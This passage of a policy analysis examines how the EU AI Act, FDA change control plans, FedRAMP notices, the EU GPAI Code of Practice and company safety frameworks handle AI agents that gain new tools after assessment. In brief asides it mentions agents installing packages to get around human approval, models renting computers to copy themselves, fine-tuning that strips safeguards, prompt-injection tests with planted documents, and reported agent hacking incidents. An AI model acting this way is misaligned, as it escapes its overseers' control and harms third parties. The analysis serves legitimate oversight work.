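Article 3(23) works best when someone can compare a system before and after a particular event. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide's test was meant for firmware updates and separate software patches, whereas an agent's behaviour can change continuously. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. For example, the recruitment assistant might store notes about which candidates each manager preferred. After six months, its comparisons might favour candidates like them, even though no single note had a noticeable effect.

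Ferrario treats such cases as a problem of identity, like the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. His example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and explanations, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

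Ferrario proposes that an AI system persists between two times only if three things are the same at both:

- its function, meaning what its makers designed it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, the set of requirements that define correct functioning in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and human oversight;
- its trustworthiness level, a measure of how well it meets those requirements.

Ferrario argues that the AI Act already reflects the first two, through intended purpose and the conformity requirements, but that it does not quantify the third. His criterion would make disputes easier to examine, since the provider and the clinicians would have to say which of the three had changed. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, because a small dip in accuracy on a single day would end the system's existence and create a new one. Ferrario allows for changes that the provider specified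 in advance, and in practice any such scheme needs a range of acceptable levels.

A range of acceptable levels brings back the problem of gradual change. Each week's version of the assistant may be close to the previous week's, but after a year the assistant may be far from the version that the company assessed. The comparison therefore has to be with the assessed version, not the latest update. Article 3(23) supports this, because it refers to the *initial* conformity assessment. It is less clear that many minor changes can together count as "a change". CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of their combined effect.

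It can also be unclear whether two copies of an agent are still the same system. After a year, two employers that bought the same recruitment assistant may have connected it to different databases, and their copies may have installed different packages. Ferrario finds no criterion in the AI Act for deciding whether two Annex III systems are the same at a given time. If one copy begins to reject qualified applicants, the provider and the authorities need to know whether other copies might have the same problem and whether the original test results still apply to any of them. Comparing version numbers would answer much of this for ordinary software, but two agents with the same version number can have different tools.

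### Changes that nobody decided to make

Article 25(1)(b) transfers the provider's duties to the party that makes a substantial modification. That party is easy to identify when an employer connects a database, but harder to identify when the assistant installs a package during a task, because no person chose the package and the assistant cannot hold legal duties.

The duty in Article 43(4) applies whoever or whatever caused the modification. If no third party made the change, the software company is presumably still the provider and has to assess the system again. This seems fair when the assistant installs a package the company did not foresee, since the company let the assistant install software and could have restricted it to an approved list. It would be less fair if the employer had removed such a restriction.

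The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial comparison. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the party "making or commissioning" a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. An employer that asks its assistant to open an old file has hardly commissioned an unfamiliar package that the assistant installs to do so, though the employer arguably has if it told the assistant to install whatever it needs.

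Data protection law is simpler. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority holds an organisation responsible for the personal data its agents process, however autonomously they act, because the organisation decides to deploy them and determines the purpose. The employer would therefore be responsible if its agent sent an interview recording to a transcription service. This principle does not settle who must repeat a conformity assessment, which requires technical knowledge the employer may not have.

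The file-storage company made Change 4, and a literal reading of Article 25(1)(b) could make it the provider of a recruitment system that it does not know exists. It is more natural to say that the company changed its own product, but then nobody has modified the assistant, even though the assistant can now delete applications. The software company could take responsibility if it knew about the change, but CERRE doubts that providers with many customers can monitor everything that happens to their systems downstream.

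### How much a provider can foresee

A provider may be tempted to write a vague first assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes unforeseen. Suppose the software company writes that its recruitment assistant "may connect to other business tools as customers require". Going only by the wording of Article 3(23), the company could argue that it had foreseen every later connector, including one that scores candidates.

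For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) prevents this by requiring the provider to determine and document the changes beforehand. That stricter wording does not directly cover new tools, but Nannini and colleagues interpret the Act similarly for agents, treating a behaviour as anticipated only if the provider also tested it and assessed its risks. This is the better reading because Article 3(23) refers to what the provider foresaw *in the conformity assessment*, which the Act defines as a process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements. A provider cannot demonstrate anything useful about a tool it has not described. It can do so for a limited class of tools, such as those that only read files in one folder, if the assistant's permissions enforce the limit.

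A broad assessment can be made in good faith, since a provider that tests its assistant with fifty connectors has to meet the requirements for all fifty. But few people can tell a broad assessment from a vague one. Providers of recruitment systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an authority may see the documents only after something has gone wrong. Ferrario recommends more precise and testable statements of intended purpose. It would be much easier for an authority to check whether an assistant had gone beyond its stated purpose if the statement said that it "compares applications for office jobs, using the CV and covering letter" than if it said that it "supports hiring".

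### Assessing every new tool or none

Requiring a new conformity assessment for every new or altered tool would be unreasonable. At the rate PromptArmor measured, an employer with ten connectors would see about four change in six weeks, mostly in ways that do not matter. CERRE warns that providers might also put off improvements to avoid the work. But if no tool change ever led to a new assessment, the assistant that gained the power to delete applications would keep its old approval.

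Under the Blue Guide's approach, a provider that assesses a system again can reuse some of its earlier tests. If it adds an email tool, it would have to test what the assistant can now send and whether a person can still stop it. It could reuse its tests of how well the assistant reads CVs, unless the new tool affected the results. Whether it did can be hard to verify for an agent, because adding a tool may change how the model uses its existing ones. The provider would need at least a few tests of the whole system to find out.

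Updating a risk assessment can also be separate from repeating the formal procedure. Orrick explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must update their risk assessments and technical documentation whether or not a change is a substantial modification. CERRE similarly argues that routine changes should stay outside the AI Act's rules on substantial modification, because the duty to monitor systems after release already covers them. Separating the two would let a provider review every change briefly and examine only a few closely, but it would not help with tools the provider does not know about.

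Some changes that do not require a new assessment still matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley study what they call update opacity, in which an expert user cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Suppose a personnel officer has learned that the recruitment assistant undervalues foreign qualifications, and corrects for it. The provider then connects a better database of qualifications, which needs no new assessment because the change was planned in the original conformity assessment. The assistant becomes more accurate, but the officer does not know this and keeps correcting. Her decisions get worse because she now favours candidates with foreign qualifications by mistake.

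Ferrario and Hatherley face a dilemma much like the one about reassessment. Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss, telling them nothing would leave the officer with outdated habits, and stopping updates would let the system deteriorate as conditions change. They propose measuring the system against its trustworthiness profile and informing the people concerned when a change passes a set threshold, even if the system remains within its assessed limits. They accept that no single method can set the right measures or thresholds for every system. Agents are also harder to measure because someone has to test the assistant with the tools a particular employer has connected. If the software company tests only its standard version, its results will not reflect a package or connector that exists at only one employer.

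## Changes approved in advance for medical software and government cloud services

The AI Act lets a provider include future changes in its first assessment, but it gives little guidance on how precisely to describe them. Two US regimes are more detailed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a list of future changes along with the device. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, lets suppliers make most changes without approval if they report them on a fixed schedule.

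### What a medical change plan contains

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is a poor fit for software that is retrained every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a manufacturer make a change without a new submission if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has approved or cleared.

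The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for AI software. The FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. It also states whether software will make the change automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way or differ between hospitals or patients.
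- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It fixes the pass mark before the tests.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the combined effect of them all.

The manufacturer links each change to a specific test. If the changed device fails the test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not make the change. The FDA also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it.

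In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company sells software that analyses photographs of skin lesions and has validated it with one camera. The plan lets the company extend the software to other phones and tablets if their cameras meet stated minimum specifications and the software reaches a set level of performance on them. The company then adds two phones that meet both conditions and does not need a new submission. It would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients.

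Changes under a plan must also keep the device within its intended use. In another example, a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care monitor that could only detect instability as it began, and notices that it can now predict when a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer needs a new submission before adding prediction to the device's stated uses. It will probably also need one if it makes a listed change but departs from the protocol, for instance by judging the results against a different reference standard. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, so the FDA can seek to have it seized.

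EU medical device law has no close equivalent. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published guidance on significant software changes, and CERRE recommends drawing on the guidance's flowchart and worked examples to write similar lists under the AI Act. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidance covers only devices still on the market under certificates from older EU rules. Manufacturers manage changes to other devices mainly through their own quality systems and the outside bodies that certify them. The same article finds that the AI Act does not specify how detailed a provider's description of planned changes must be, and it considers the FDA's plan the most developed model available.

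### A lung-scan program updated under its plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's manufacturer, Imvaria, developed a second version under a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if those details are missing.

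Under the main test, which the protocol set in advance, version 2 would pass if the data ruled out a loss of ten percentage points or more in either sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, or three more correct results in each group. These gains could be due to chance, but the data ruled out a ten-point loss in either measure, so version 2 passed.

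A version that detected slightly fewer cases than version 1 could also have passed. Several such updates could add up to a serious loss, which is why comparing updates with version 1 matters. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a company that keeps reusing those patients may tailor its software to them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

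Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say the FDA authorised the plan together with the original device. The FDA database also has an entry for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", cleared on 7 November 2025, so the plan may have been added or revised then.

Few manufacturers use such plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. This may be partly because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that companies generally lock their models after authorisation, which is probably another reason. The FDA therefore has little experience even with the fairly predictable changes that these plans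 were designed for.

Public documents for 74% of the plans described how the manufacturer would tell users about changes. Most of these manufacturers relied on labels or instructions for use, which a doctor who already knows the software may never reread. Only a third used notices in the software itself.

### Notice instead of permission for government cloud services

FedRAMP used to require cloud suppliers to get approval for significant changes. A change is significant if it is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, a definition that *Significant Changes*, FedRAMP's page on the older process, takes from the US standards agency NIST. According to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the approval requirement gave suppliers a reason to build separate versions of their services for the government. FedRAMP now wants agencies to get new features sooner.

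The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from 24 June. Suppliers that already hold a certification can adopt them voluntarily until 1 January 2027, when they become mandatory, with a further grace period. The supplier first has to decide which class a change belongs to:

| Class of change | Examples | When the supplier gives notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
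| Routine recurring | Regular patches, refreshed access tokens | No notice | Internal record of the classification |
| Adaptive | A larger than normal feature improvement, or a new model in an approved AI service that exposes no federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing | Impact analysis and a summary of any new risks |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for example through a new outside service | At least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after verification | Impact analysis, updated plans, any new risks and any security assessment report |
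| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another certification class | These notice rules do not apply | A new assessment |

The supplier sends the notices to "all necessary parties", including the agencies that use the service. Each notice gives the reason for the change, its effect on customers, the plan for checking it and the name of the person who approved it. The supplier must publish notices in a form that both people and software can read. In an emergency, it can make the change first and send the documents afterwards.

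An FDA reviewer sees a planned change and the test for it before the manufacturer makes the change. Under FedRAMP, the supplier classifies its own change, and often nobody outside the company examines it first. FedRAMP can ask for the supplier's records, and it can require a supplier under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. Otherwise, the customer bears more of the risk. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, an earlier version of the rules, the officials who authorise a service should take into account that its supplier may change it. The advantage is that suppliers can make changes that nobody foresaw when the service was certified.

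### A change plan for the office assistant

The FDA's phone example suggests how a plan could cover tools nobody has named yet. The plan would describe a kind of tool by its properties, set limits on it, and require a test of each tool before use. Its wording would need to be precise. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the vague statement that "the model may be fine-tuned" with an entry that specifies the method, the purpose, a minimum of 200 labelled examples, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects.

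Suppose the software company writes this plan for its office assistant, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

1. Permitted change: the employer may connect tools that search and read its own files and records.
2. Limits: each tool uses a login that the storage service restricts to reading. For people outside the organisation, the login shows only names, contact details and appointment times.
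3. Test: before use, the company runs 200 standard office tasks with the tool connected. The assistant may fail at most three more than the originally assessed version did. It must also ignore hidden instructions in 50 planted documents, and every attempt to edit or delete a file must fail.
4. After connection: the harness regularly compares the tool's full definition with the tested copy, and disconnects the tool if they differ.
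5. Everything else: any other tool, package or account needs a separate assessment.

Such a plan would be voluntary for the ordinary assistant. The company could adapt it for the recruitment version and include it in the conformity assessment, which would support a claim that the company had foreseen these connections.

The plan covers change 1, the applicant database, only in a limited form. The employer can connect a view of the database that shows names and interview times. The employer needs a new assessment if it wants the assistant to read the applications themselves.

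The software package in change 2 falls outside the plan. The company could add a list of tested packages, but an assistant often looks for a package because it has come across something unexpected, such as an old file format. The new account in change 3 is even harder to include, because each outside service has its own terms, charges and ways of storing data, which the company cannot test in its own workspace.

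The plan does not permit change 4, but it limits the damage. The employer could have connected the file-storage tool under the plan while the tool was read-only. When the supplier adds the power to delete files, the harness detects that the tool's definition has changed and disconnects the tool. If the supplier changed the tool's behaviour without changing its definition, this check would not detect the change, but the restricted login would still prevent deletion.

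FedRAMP's rules could apply to some of the changes that this plan leaves out. Suppose the employer is a federal agency and the assistant is a certified cloud service. The agency makes change 1, so the rules for suppliers do not apply. In change 3, sending federal data to a new transcription service would probably count as a transformative change, and the company would have to give notice at least 30 business days (six weeks) in advance. Because the assistant could open an account with that service in a minute, the company would have to block such accounts or decide in advance which services the assistant may sign up for.

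For change 4, the notice might come too late. If the file-storage supplier is also certified, it might treat the delete function as an adaptive change and report it up to two weeks after adding it. FedRAMP's classification of token refreshes as routine is also a poor fit for agents. It makes sense when the new token carries the same rights as the old one, but a new token can give an agent access to a whole new set of files, even if its harness creates tokens routinely.

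### Changes that nobody can list beforehand

The main weakness of a change plan is that someone has to list and test the changes in advance. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes these plans as the key regulatory mechanism for medical agents that keep changing after release, including self-improving agents. This seems too optimistic unless the developer tightly restricts how the agent can change.

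*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows how tight the restrictions may have to be. It describes agents for credit decisions in which only the harness can change. Both the set of possible edits and the rule for accepting them are fixed, so a provider can document the possible versions and the rule before deployment. In the experiments, the harness's text never exceeded 253 characters. An assistant that can install any package has no comparable list of possible versions.

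Even a short list of permitted tools can produce too many combinations to test. With ten optional connectors, an employer can choose among 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sets. If the company tests the assistant with no connectors, with each connector alone and with all ten together, it has tested twelve sets and left 1,012 untested. Most of these will probably cause no trouble, especially if every connector can only read. But a connector that reads private files and another that posts messages could together leak information, even if each passed its test alone. The FDA's impact assessment is meant to cover such interactions. Assessing them is feasible for three or four planned updates to a scanner but much harder for an agent with dozens of tools.

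Agents can also use a new ability before anyone notices it. The maker of the intensive-care monitor discovered the monitor's predictive ability in testing and could decide whether to offer it to hospitals. If the office assistant installs a package that can send email, the assistant may use it to send a message during the same task.

US regulators have not yet settled how to handle changes to AI agents. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* finds no US supervisory template for controlling them, and notes that the banking regulators' April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests rerunning benchmark tests on modified devices and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

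### An approved update that upsets other systems

A plan can also fail when the change is on the list and passes every test. CERRE's hospital example, in which recalibrating a program for surgical risk can impair a ward alarm, involves four AI systems from different suppliers that pass information to one another:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
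- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It gives an early alarm for patients in A's high-risk class and tolerates larger changes in the others, so that nurses do not face constant false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of whether a patient is getting worse.

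A's change plan covers the recalibration, but B and C may then receive scores outside the range that their own suppliers tested.

A better score can do harm. Suppose that the old version of A overestimated the risk for many elderly patients, so C monitored them closely, and C's supplier chose the alarm settings to suit those scores. For a 78-year-old woman in the high-risk class, C might sound an alarm when her pulse passed 110. The new version of A correctly puts her in a lower class, where the alarm sounds at 130. After the operation she starts to bleed internally and her pulse rises to 120. The old settings would have brought a nurse, but C now sounds no alarm, and D may treat her as ready for an ordinary bed.

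A's supplier may have followed its plan perfectly, since the plan's test was whether A predicted complications better, and A did. The FDA's guidance suggests that manufacturers consider testing their software with other equipment that uses its output, which might have revealed the problem. But A's supplier would need to know that this hospital uses the score to set alarms, and other hospitals may use it differently. The supplier could at least limit how many patients may change risk class in one update, and warn customers when an update exceeds that limit.

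The hospital is in the best position to check the combination, because it knows how the four systems are connected. It could run last year's patient records through the new version of A, feed the scores to C, and count how many emergencies C would now miss. It would need a copy of the new version before the update went live, and permission from C's supplier. FedRAMP's schedule for transformative changes would give the hospital at least six weeks' notice. But A's supplier would probably see a recalibration as a normal improvement, and under FedRAMP's rules for adaptive changes it could report the update up to two weeks after the ward had started using it.

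## How the EU code of practice reopens a model's risk report

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover finished products such as the office assistant. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model inside the assistant, because many other products may run on the same model. Unlike the high-risk rules, these rules already apply. A voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models names "access to additional tools" as a possible reason to update a model's risk report.

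### Which models carry systemic-risk duties

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model and explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it.

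Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision.

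In the running example, the company that supplied the language model has these duties if the model is advanced enough, but the software company that built the assistant and the employer that bought it do not.

### What a Model Report has to justify

Model providers can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out measures on systemic risk. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, and a provider may choose another adequate method.

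Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin the company has allowed. It always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also describes the company's tests, its safeguards, and its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems.

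The company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so it writes some of its own triggers for re-assessment. An FDA change plan, by contrast, lists permitted changes. For example, a company might argue that its model is unlikely to escape human control because the model cannot rent computers to run copies of itself. The company should then list access to rented computing power as a condition that would reopen the question.

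The first assessment already covers tools. The Code applies to models and not to systems, but Samwald and colleagues list access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk. Tests must match how the company expects people to use the model, including the tools the model will have. The company bases this expectation on the integrations it is planning and those it knows of for similar models. A company that has tested its model with a web browser and a workspace for running code has therefore covered many of the tools the model gains later.

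Under the Code's definitions, two copies of a model with different tools are versions of the same model, so adding a tool does not require a separate report. The existing report must describe the versions on offer and how their risks differ.

### When the company must update the report

A company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

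- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
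- New developments, such as better test methods, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

This is much more explicit about tools than the AI Act's definition of substantial modification. But the Code does not define "materially", and it sets no threshold for the number of tools or users. The most sensible reading ties the word to the justification, so that a tool is material if it could change the company's conclusion about at least one systemic risk. Adding a third calendar service would not do that, but adding the first tool that lets agents spend money might.

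The company makes this judgment itself, at least at first, so it matters who inside the company decides. A product manager who wants to launch a connector next week has a reason to call it minor. Under one arrangement the Code accepts, senior research or product managers are responsible for the risks, and a different executive, who runs neither research nor product, supports and monitors their work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that the division of responsibilities needed more clarification than the accompanying rules on resources and risk culture.

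If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the company must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market. Otherwise, it should finish them within a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for the update. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The company normally gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

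A company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. The exemption for unchanged models leaves out the word "materially", so on a literal reading, a single new tool would rule it out.

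The six-month rule therefore limits how long small changes can add up without review, much like the periodic review CERRE suggests for high-risk systems. It would not necessarily cover the office assistant's model, which may be older, cheaper and no longer among its provider's most capable.

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. These can depend on time, training compute, the number of people with access or the model's affordances, among other things. A company could make every new category of tool a trigger point, but the Code does not require it to.

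### Monitoring the model in use

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires companies to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a model's risk report needs updating. Samwald and colleagues list eleven methods, including collecting users' feedback, searching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Companies must take the list into account but do not have to adopt every method.

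The Code is stricter about a model provider's own products. A provider that also sells an assistant must monitor the model as part of that assistant, but it has no equally specific duty for assistants that other companies build on the model. The provider must keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only as far as it knows.

Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable versions on the market, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has been assessed. These evaluators could connect tools that the company never tried.

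On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed monitoring with companies that had signed the Code. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the Office explained how analysing a model's use can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5. Information about how people use a model and how it behaves complements the tests before release and helps at several stages of the risk assessment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives much the same account. Neither source reports that the Office made usage analysis compulsory.

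By analyzing usage, a provider could notice changes that no single customer would. Suppose that 2% of the agents running on a model have a tool that can spend money when the model is released, and 30% do a year later. The model is unchanged and each customer has made an ordinary business decision, but the model's use has probably changed materially. The provider can detect this only if it can see which tools its customers connect, and many of those tools run on other companies' computers.

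### Fine-tuning slightly and connecting fifty tools

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, they use training compute, the number of operations spent on training. Under this indicator, a company becomes the provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even then, its documentation need only cover the modification. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still expects to assess individual cases.

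Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

A third of this is 10<sup>25</sup>. A publisher now fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on 10 million tokens of its own books:

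6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

The publisher used less than a millionth of the original compute, so it does not become the model's provider. It would have to train on more than 8 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

A travel company connects fifty tools to the same model, including email, a payment service, a web browser and a workspace for running code, without changing the model itself. This uses no training compute, and neither would connecting five hundred tools. The company does not become the model's provider either, although its agent can now do far more in the world than the publisher's version, which writes in a different style.

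Compute can also be a misleading measure for fine-tuning. A small amount of training may be enough to remove a model's safeguards, but under the compute test, the person who removed them would usually not take on a provider's duties. The Code requires safeguards that are robust against such attacks.

Still, there are good reasons not to treat the travel company as a model provider. It has changed the system around the model, which other rules in the Act cover, and it probably lacks the access and expertise to test the model for systemic risks. The Commission also wants companies to be able to build on existing models without heavy duties. It justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code also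 expects it to consider the tools that others will connect.

Under the Code, additional tools and further training are both reasons to update a Model Report. But the model provider can't update the report for tools it doesn't know about, and the compute test does not require the travel company to disclose its fifty tools to the provider.

### One employer's tool and a tool for every customer

Even if the model provider knew about all four changes to the office assistant, it would rarely have to reopen its risk report. The Code concerns risks that can spread at scale, and only one employer, with a few hundred staff, uses the assistant.

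When the employer connects its applicant database (change 1), the assistant may treat some applicants unfairly. This could be serious for them, but it does not undermine a judgment about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Even if thousands of employers did the same, it might not count as a systemic risk under the Act, because comparing CVs does not require the capabilities of the most advanced models. But the Code includes discrimination among the matters companies consider when looking for further systemic risks, so a provider that saw its model screening applicants across much of Europe's job market would have reason to examine whether this is one.

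Installing one package (change 2) is even less likely to matter, since a careful provider will have tested the model in a workspace where it can install software. It could matter if monitoring showed that agents at many customers were installing packages to get around human approval. The provider would then have learned something about the model's tendencies, which are another of the Code's grounds for an update.

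A single account with a transcription service (change 3) would not reopen the report. But suppose the provider plans to launch a feature that lets every customer's agents open accounts and spend up to €200 without approval. The provider would be deliberately giving its model a new class of tool. Agents could use it to rent computers, so the provider would have to test whether the model could use those computers to attack other systems or run copies of itself. If the original justification assumed that the model had no money, one of its listed conditions would have come about. The provider would have to complete a new assessment and update the report before the launch.

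Scale also affects how often rare failures occur. If one agent in 10,000 misused the feature in a given week, an employer with a single assistant would probably never see it happen. A provider with two million agents would see about 200 cases a week. Most might be harmless, such as an unwanted subscription, but a few could involve rented computers.

In change 4, a file-storage supplier adds file deletion to its connector. If the model provider offers this connector to all its customers, the change reaches many agents at once, but deleting office files is still far from a systemic risk. The deadline is also less clear, because the supplier made the change. The requirement to assess first seems to apply to changes the model provider knows about before customers receive them. For a supplier's change, a more natural deadline would be a reasonable time after the provider finds out.

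The Code therefore does little to protect people affected by a single deployer's new tool. If the assistant treats an applicant unfairly, the applicant would have to rely on the rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, or on other laws, such as data protection law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, although they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. In an implementing regulation, the Commission cites its powers to evaluate models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through programming interfaces or to source code. With such access, an expert could connect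 new tools to a model and check whether its report's conclusions still hold.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these are insufficient. Such discussions may be useful for a question as unsettled as when new tools are "material", since the Office can compare how several companies handle it. But they also leave outsiders with few examples to learn from.

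*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the first public test of the new powers, which concerns a different matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

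The Commission does not appear to have used its powers against a provider that added tools without updating its Model Report. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a case, because the full reports go only to the AI Office. Under the Code, providers publish summaries of their reports and updates only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A deployer may therefore have to ask the provider whether it tested a model with a particular kind of tool.

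## Developers' safety frameworks and US state laws on modified models

The EU Code leaves model providers to judge, at least at first, whether a new tool matters. Some providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, which they publish in safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

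### What makes each company assess again

The current editions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in April. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, but the company does not appear to have published one by early December.

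All three frameworks deal mainly with extreme harms, such as those from biological weapons or large cyberattacks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies differ in what they assess and in what makes them do it again:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | All its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, in one report | Each new or updated deployment that might reach a danger threshold not yet dealt with | Each new model, and later versions if they are materially more capable |
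| What leads to a new assessment | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | A frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model | New capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks |
| Whether new tools count | Not named as a trigger | Yes, if they are significant enough to make an earlier report out of date | Not named as a trigger, but tests should include likely additions |
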